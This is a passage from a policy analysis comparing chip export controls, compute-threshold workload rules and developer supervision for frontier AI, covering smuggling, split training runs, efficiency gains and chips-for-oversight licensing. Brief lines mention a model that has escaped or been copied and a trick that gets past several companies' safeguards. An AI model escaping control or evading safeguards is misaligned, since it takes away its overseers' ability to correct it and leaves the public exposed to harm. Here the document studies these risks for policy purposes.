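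A compute provider's billing records can show that a developer has greatly understated the size of a run, but only if that provider supplied most of the chips. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations equally among five providers. Each would record 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20% of the 10^26 threshold, and none would reach the first warning level in Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme.

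Dividing a training run among several providers is a legal way to avoid the law if it applies only when one provider's own count of compute passes the threshold. If the law applies to the whole run, the developer has the same duties however many providers it uses, and it breaks the law if it hides the total.

Providers could report how much computing power each customer uses to a government office that adds up the totals. The office would need to know who owned each customer, since a developer could rent through several subsidiaries. Its detailed records of which companies were using large amounts of computing power would be valuable to spies and competitors. Providers in other countries might refuse to take part.

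Dividing one run among distant sites is also technically difficult, because the sites have to keep their copies of the model consistent. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Sending that much over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes

800 × 8 ÷ 100 = 64 seconds.

If each training step takes a few seconds, sending full results between sites after every step would slow the run enormously. Researchers have developed methods that let each site work alone for longer before combining the results. This requires much less communication, but the model may be worse than one trained at a single site with the same number of operations.

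In 2024 Prime Intellect, a start-up, used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP,

less than a thousandth of 10^26. The experiment is evidence that the method works, but not that it works at the scale of today's leading models. A large company that connects its own data centres with very fast links is in a much better position than a group of strangers using the internet.

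Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to compute-based rules, and notes that workload classifiers become less accurate when a job is spread across providers. He also describes ways to find undeclared data centres from their heat or electricity use, but dividing a run among smaller sites would make each one harder to notice. No published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

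A developer may use several sites because it cannot get enough electricity at one, so using several is not in itself evidence of evasion. The November export rule sensibly adds together linked data centres that share a workload, and a domestic training rule could do the same.

### Better methods and weaker thresholds

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. As it improves, a developer can reach the same capability with a smaller training run. The table shows how much compute a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need if the requirement fell threefold or sixfold a year.

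| | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years at the faster rate, a model with this capability would fall below the EU's threshold as well as California's. At the slower rate, it would still be just above the EU's.

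Export controls would also become less effective. A supplier can rent about 750 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, and a run of 10^26 FLOP on those chips would now take more than ten years. After two years of threefold annual improvement, the same chips could reach the same capability in about 14 months. With sixfold annual improvement, they would take three and a half months.

These rates are very uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14 months), which means it fell 2.8-fold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). At the slow end, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would still take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, roughly 11 times as much as if the compute needed fell sixfold a year.

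The 2024 estimate also measured how well models predict text, and used models released up to 2023. The compute needed for dangerous abilities could fall at a different rate. Some improvements help only in very large runs, while others, such as better reinforcement learning, may raise a model's abilities without changing its text prediction score. Legislators therefore cannot safely write one rate into a law for the next ten years.

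The rules lose force mainly against companies that reach an old level of capability later with less compute, because the leading developers use most efficiency gains to build more capable models. The danger from these later models depends partly on whether governments and businesses have had time to prepare. For example, a model that can find flaws in software does less damage once its targets have fixed those flaws.

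Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. The higher threshold would suit a rule aimed only at the most advanced models, but models that reproduce older capabilities with less compute would escape it sooner. The AI Act allows changes to the threshold but contains no formula for making them automatically.

A law's wording can also go out of date. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* pointed out in early 2025 that the EU's rules apply to "models", while much of the risk may come from systems that combine models with other software. A developer could turn an existing model into a much more powerful agent without a new training run. Regulators can interpret "model" broadly, but a company might then dispute whether the law allows that interpretation.

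### Staying outside a developer rule

A large company might try to avoid a revenue threshold by putting its AI research into a subsidiary with no sales. The California and New York laws prevent this by counting the revenue of affiliates. But if a large company supplies a laboratory's chips and owns a minority stake in it without controlling it, the laws may count only the laboratory's own revenue.

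A developer gains little by moving its head office to another state if the law applies wherever its model is used, as New York's does. Keeping the model out of the state would be expensive for a company selling a chatbot, but much easier for one that used its model only for research in its own offices.

A developer with revenue close to $500 million could also put off some sales until January, delaying the heavier state duties by a year. Few investors would accept slower growth in return for fewer safety reports, so this is more likely when a company is already near the threshold for other reasons. It would not help the leading developers.

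Developers have more freedom in how they assess themselves. Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 60% on a test of biological knowledge, and its next model scores 65%. California's law would let the company raise the threshold to 70% if it published its reasons. The change might be justified if the old test proved too easy, but an outsider would find that hard to judge without the full results. German banks similarly had a reason to trust models that understated their risks.

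Because California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, the company also has a reason to keep its promises vague. A breach is harder to prove when the company has promised to "use appropriate safeguards" than when it has promised two weeks of outside testing before every release.

There has been little time to learn how developers behave under these laws. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the main duties in New York and Illinois do not begin until 2027. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026.

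An early lack of cases can be misleading, as chip smuggling shows. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne, and prosecutors brought charges almost two and a half years later. Breaches by developers could take longer to emerge because no goods cross a border and much of the evidence is in confidential reports to officials or in internal records that nobody outside the company sees. A first year without cases under SB 53 could therefore mean careful compliance or many undetected breaches.

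Employees are again the people most likely to know when a developer breaks the rules. California's law protects AI company staff who report serious dangers but does not pay them. Even if it offered 30% of the fine, as the chip bill would, the maximum award for one violation would be $300,000. An employee with shares in a frontier developer could lose much more than that if reporting a violation lowered the company's value.

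### Costs, detection, punishment and reversal

Rules on chips, workloads and developers differ in how much evasion costs, who is likely to discover it, whom a government can punish and whether anyone can undo the damage.

| | Chips | Workloads | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of evasion | High for smuggled chips, low for legal use abroad | Low for false reports, higher for training across distant sites | Low for lenient self-assessment, high for leaving a market |
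| Chance of detection | Perhaps a quarter of smuggling becomes known | Unknown, and lower if several providers are involved | Unknown, because regulators know the company but see little of its work |
| Who can be punished | Exporters and brokers, rarely the final buyers | Providers and customers within the country's reach | The developer, though some fines are very small |
| Can the breach be reversed? | Rarely, once the chips have reached China | Provider can stop a run, but nobody can recall every copy of a finished model | Company can repeat a skipped test, but not undo harm from a released model |

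The cost of smuggling shows how much protection a chip control gives. In the September indictment, each H100 server cost about $280,000. With the usual eight chips per server, 100,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion. If smuggled chips cost 1.5 to 2 times as much, the buyer would pay an extra $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion. A start-up probably could not afford this, but a government or one of China's largest technology companies could.

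For a developer, breaking a rule can cost less than following it. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about every 26 minutes. If a two-week delay for tests would let a competitor release first, the fine alone gives the company almost no reason to wait. Damage to its reputation and lawsuits may matter much more, but only if somebody discovers the breach.

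People who smuggle chips risk much harsher penalties. The Justice Department says conspiring to violate US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. But American prosecutors can reach a broker in California more easily than a buyer in China, where trading in these chips is legal. The detection figure is a guess at the share of smuggled chips that become publicly known, not at anyone's chance of going to prison. Megaspeed's missing processors, for example, count towards the documented total even though prosecutors have announced no charges.

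Quick detection matters most for workloads. A provider that discovers a forbidden training run on day 10 can cut off access to the chips, leaving the customer with an unfinished model. By day 40, the customer may have finished training and copied the model to another country. A smuggled chip loses much of its value within a few years as faster ones appear, but a copied model can run on each new generation of hardware.

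## Which kind of rule should lead, and how they could be combined

Governments have limited staff, money and political support, so they must decide whether to focus mainly on controlling chips or on supervising developers. They could also use each kind of rule to enforce the other, for example by allowing advanced chips to be sold only to companies that accept safety oversight.

### The argument for chips

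Supporters of leading with chip rules argue that frontier work requires large numbers of advanced chips, that very few companies make those chips, and that a chip rule applies to anyone who has them, including a developer that regulators have never heard of.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) supports the first two claims. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas internationally controlled nuclear-related goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield also expects that a leading training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP. At 40% utilisation over 100 days, that would take about 58 million H100s, around four times as many as were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so no start-up could pay for such a run and it would be hard for anyone to hide.

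Belfield says his plan would make much less sense if models stopped improving with more compute, or if better algorithms or distributed training made big clusters unnecessary. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a high-performing model far more cheaply than its American competitors despite export controls. But Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. A company with good methods and many chips can do more than one with good methods alone, so scarce hardware still constrains companies that want to lead. It is less of a constraint on a company that only wants to match an older, dangerous model.

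The claim about unknown holders is legally sound for exported chips. The November 2026 rule on renting out chips can require anyone who possesses the hardware to get a licence, even a data centre operator that had no part in importing it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). However, this legal duty does not help officials find the holder. There is also no similar federal duty for chips inside the United States, since President Trump revoked the order that made owners report large clusters.

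Even when officials find a cluster, its owner may be able to tell them only who uses it and for what. Officials would have to ask the developer how it tests and contains its models.

### The argument for developers

Two companies with identical chips can pose very different risks if only one of them contains its models properly. Few companies work at the frontier, so a government can examine each one, and all of them have staff, customers and assets to lose if they break the law.

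ARI's federal plan includes duties that depend on this kind of access. Each developer would name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and the framework would have to state when the company would stop developing or using a model. Examiners could check compliance with these duties at the company but not by inspecting chips.

Supporters of chip controls can reply that careless conduct matters only if a company can build something dangerous. A careless developer with 1,000 chips would need years for a training run that one with 100,000 chips could finish in a month. This is a good reason to use computing power to decide whom to examine first, but computing power does not help a regulator distinguish between the leading developers, which all have enough chips.

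The number of frontier companies may also grow, as ARI expects. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that rules for organisations work poorly for open-weight models and for decentralised projects, where no single organisation is responsible. Chip controls miss many of the same projects, because modifying an open-weight model takes relatively little computing power. The paper also warns that companies may treat rules for organisations as paperwork.

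Punishment is the weakest part of the case for current developer rules, because the fines in the American state laws are tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue. A government that controls the chip supply can withhold chips, and losing access to them would hurt a developer more than these fines.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Choosing between chip controls and developer rules involves the same compromise, because chips are easier to count but developers' conduct is more directly related to the danger. Developer rules should lead where a government can examine the developer, but chip controls may be its only tool when it cannot do so because the developer is abroad or unknown.

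### Whether the lessons from finance carry over

Bank regulation offers useful comparisons, but frontier AI differs from lending in ways that affect both kinds of rule.

| | Banks and lending | Frontier AI | Rule it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving activity | Banks can sell loans quickly | Clusters take a long time to build, but anyone can rent them | Chip rules that cover rental |
| Measuring risk | Long records of past losses | Chips are easy to count, danger is hard to estimate | Developer rules, with compute as a filter |
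| Speed of change | Cycles of several years | Weeks to a few quarters | Developer rules |
| Number of firms | Hundreds in one country | Perhaps a dozen | Developer rules, with chip rules as a backup |
| Reversing a loss | Government can repay depositors | Nobody can recall every copy of a model | Either, if it acts before the harm |
| Lender of last resort | Central bank | None | Developer rules with emergency powers |

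In Britain, branches of foreign banks replaced about a third of the lending that regulated banks cut. Something similar could happen in AI if strict rules led a developer to give up some of its rented chips and the provider rented them to a company the rules didn't cover. Companies outside the frontier have plenty of hardware, though most lack the staff and methods of frontier developers. A chip rule would still apply to the company that took over the chips, just as a minimum haircut still applies to a bond after a bank sells it.

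The comparison with haircuts fails on measuring risk. A haircut covers the loss that a bond might suffer, and past prices give some idea of how large that loss could be. A chip has no comparable risk of its own. The same H100 can be used to recommend shoes or to help train a model that could design a weapon, so a regulator has to know about the user.

Supervisors can also adapt faster, because they can change what they ask of a company within days, while new chip features take years. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities double in anywhere from weeks to a few quarters, whereas banking cycles last years. But rules that rely on discretion are easier to reverse. He notes that US officials tightened the system for designating important nonbanks in 2023, and that a 2026 proposal would partly undo this.

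Early intervention matters more with AI developers than with banks. A central bank can lend to a sound bank during a run until depositors calm down, but nobody can give a developer back control of a model that has escaped or been copied.

Mehta proposes that company testers and outside researchers report dangerous findings to a government office. The office would pass each report to a team that specialises in, for example, cyberattacks or model theft. Each team would have prepared responses, such as isolating a network or withdrawing access. These measures depend mainly on the developer, because it controls the model. A compute provider can help by cutting off access to the chips, but only until someone copies the model to other hardware.

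Another lesson from finance is that firms that look safe individually can share a weakness. Mehta's example is a trick that gets around one company's safeguards and also works on similar systems at other companies. A supervisor who examined only one developer could miss that the whole industry was exposed.

### Chips in exchange for oversight

Belfield's plan would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight, which governments would introduce in stages over several years. Suppose every stage is in force, and a developer wants 100,000 chips for a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 87 days at 40% utilisation.

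The developer applies by notifying the regulator of the run and submitting a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants have to write similar documents. The safety case explains what the model might be able to do and how the developer will test the model and protect it from theft. Independent assessors review the case.

The developer must also prove that its security is good enough, perhaps using RAND's five security levels. In 2024, according to Belfield, no company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A regulator that required that level would have had to refuse every frontier developer, so regulators need to know what companies can achieve before they set the condition.

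Once the regulator approves, the seller delivers the chips. Each chip has a unique identity number, and a registry records the chip's current holder. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible, which gives every reseller a reason to check the next buyer.

The data centre then sends auditors anonymised reports on how much the chips are used. Auditors can also send a cryptographic test to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply may mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors check some of the chips in person. If the developer has secretly sent 5% of its chips elsewhere, an inspector who looks for 100 at random will find every one of them in place with a probability of only

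0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%.

If 1% of the chips are missing, the probability rises to 37%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch large diversions but can miss small ones.

Now suppose the usage reports reveal a second large run that the developer never declared. The regulator orders the developer to stop the run, blocks further chip deliveries, and may penalise both the developer and the data centre. If competitors' computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, a developer that started level with them and receives no more chips will have 40% as much computing power as they do after one year and 16% after two. For a leading developer, falling that far behind would be much worse than a $1 million fine.

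But losing supply would affect the developer slowly, because it still has 100,000 chips, which could complete another run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Belfield would eventually add remote switches to the chips, but these still need research, so for now only the order to stop would have an immediate effect.

The penalty may also be too severe to use. If thousands of businesses depended on the developer's models, officials might hesitate to put its future at risk over a single breach. A regulator could make the threat more believable by starting with a smaller penalty, such as delaying a quarter of the next order.

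The US government can already cut off foreign companies through the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply. Lau and colleagues report that it added Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company under investigation over missing chips, and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November 2026. The government uses the list to protect national security and foreign policy interests, not to punish a failure to test models.

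Belfield's condition would have to cover rented chips too, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few. If a cloud company could buy chips without checking its customers, a developer that had lost its approval could rent them. The cloud company would need to see proof of the developer's approval before renting out a large cluster.

### Conditions for countries

Belfield would apply the same idea to countries. An international agency would check whether each country supervised its frontier developers properly, and the countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large numbers only to countries that passed. He bases this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which links exports of nuclear material to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Only a few producer countries would have to agree at first, because the main companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands,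 Japan and South Korea.

The condition would discourage countries from becoming "compute havens", places whose weak rules attract developers as the low taxes of tax havens attract companies. A haven could keep its existing chips, but these would fall behind newer ones within a few years.

The United States came close to such a system with the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule set security and reporting conditions for access to chips and created programmes for approved users, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. BIS never enforced it, and the rule that replaced it in November 2026 ended the programme for approved data centres, as Katten reports.

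The November rule depends mainly on where a customer or its parent is based, not on how carefully the customer develops its models. Under Belfield's plan, China could in principle qualify by accepting inspections, though he thinks an agency of US allies that excludes China is more likely.

An international system would also take a long time to set up. The IAEA began work 11 years after the United States first proposed international control of nuclear material (dates from Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*).

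### Using provider records and exempting supervised developers

A simpler combination would use compute providers' records to check what developers report. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold in the American state laws, but its provider's records show that it used 100,000 chips for 40 days, enough for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The difference could come from experiments, chatbot traffic or unreported training. The provider may not know which. An examiner with access to the developer's own records could find out, but might never ask without the provider's records to prompt the question.

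Toner and Fist also think duties on providers can supplement developer rules by helping to identify models that developers should be reporting. This combination would cost relatively little, since providers already keep billing records, but it would also have to cover developers that own their chips.

A government could also apply chip controls only to companies that are not supervised as developers. The November rule already exempts American companies from its new country licences, whether or not anyone examines their safety practices. If the exemption required such an examination, developers would have a reason to cooperate.

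An exempt company could still pass its chips to someone else, so it would have to report any transfer or large rental. An unknown developer in the United States would escape both sets of rules, since it would be unsupervised and its chips would never cross a border. A domestic register of large clusters would close much of this gap, and few organisations would have to register.

### Legal authority

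US export law gives officials power over chips that leave the country, but not over a sale from Nvidia to an American developer. Officials would therefore need another law to apply Belfield's condition at home. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 national security law, to require reports from developers of very large models, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explains.

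In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock (2024) lists export regulations, the president's emergency economic powers and that act among the most promising existing authorities. But the Institute for Law & AI, which published the memo, concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models and chips would almost certainly need new legislation.

It is also unclear whether a president can make developers submit their models for government vetting. In May 2026, Lawfare considered the Defense Production Act, the emergency economic powers and the Communications Act as possible legal grounds, and dismissed the last two. ARI says the Trump administration is nevertheless blocking the release of some frontier models, using criteria the administration has not specified.

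The legal basis for controlling rented chips is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that BIS previously treated cloud services as outside the export rules and had supported a bill to extend its powers, which suggests that BIS thought it needed new legislation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier rental arrangements "contestable". If a court rejected the new controls, Chinese companies could return to renting large clusters abroad until Congress acted.

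In December 2026, chip controls were closer to becoming federal law than developer rules were. Congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip measures in the annual defence bill. The FRONTIER Act, which would regulate developers, was still being rewritten, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models.

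### Power over supply

An office that can refuse chips can stop a company's work without proving in court that the company has done anything wrong. Chip licensing already gives officials a lot of discretion. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The approvals followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive and included chips for Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then.

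It is not always clear who makes the decisions, either. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. If the same officials could refuse chips to American developers, an administration might use that power to reward its supporters or punish its critics.

A law could limit this danger by setting clear criteria and deadlines, requiring written reasons, and letting companies appeal to a court. ARI's plan for developers includes comparable limits. Courts would review emergency orders, and the whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

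### Surveillance

Combining the rules would bring providers' records together with developers' secrets, so a leak could do more damage. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the checking, why companies should trust them and how they would protect the information they collected. They suggest limiting on-chip monitoring to a few facts, such as whether training had passed a compute threshold, or to snapshots of a model's weights. A complete snapshot would be far more sensitive than a compute total, because anyone who stole it would have a copy of the model.

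In 2016, the FBI demanded Apple's help to open a suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid another company to break into the phone before the court heard the case, so it remained unclear whether the government could compel such help. A similar dispute could arise if officials wanted to use chip monitoring for ordinary criminal investigations. The law could forbid this and keep the data separate. For most checks, an office could compare the provider's total with the developer's and open the detailed records only when the totals differed.

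### Foreign chips and hidden clusters

Countries that fear losing access to American chips have a reason to make or buy others. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former member of Congress, compares the chip bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. According to the column, which gives no source, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from over 300,000 a year earlier. Demand for AI chips was rising anyway, so the figures do not show that export controls caused the increase.

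Belfield replies that existing controls already create this incentive. In 2024 he thought a separate supply chain was years or decades away. But his condition would extend the incentive to countries that now buy American chips freely. According to Bernabei and colleagues, France's AI Commission has complained that Biden's order strengthened American dominance. Chatham House advises US allies not to depend too heavily on technology they do not control.

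The plan also needs those allies' help. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) finds that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or of US rules on foreign-made products, but can usually impose some chip controls of their own. A lack of legal powers therefore does not fully explain why their controls differ from American ones. Sharing control over the conditions might make allies more willing to take part, but it would give Washington less power to decide who gets chips.

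Strict chip rules can also push developers towards hardware that is harder to monitor. Toner and Fist warn that if rules for large clusters become too burdensome, companies may train frontier models on scattered or less advanced chips instead. At 2024 prices of roughly $1 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, and a review that keeps 100,000 chips idle for two weeks adds about $34 million. If the developer could avoid the review by using smaller sites that required 20% more computing power, it would spend an extra $14 million on the run but save $20 million overall, and the regulator would no longer know about the run.

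A two-day review would cost less than $5 million, so the developer would have little reason to avoid it. Counting the chips at linked sites together would also help, unless the developer moved to older chips that the rule did not cover. Toner and Fist therefore suggest light duties for providers, such as checking the identity of very large customers and asking how they plan to use the chips. A government can place heavier duties, such as safety tests and outside examinations, on the developer, which cannot escape them by changing its hardware.
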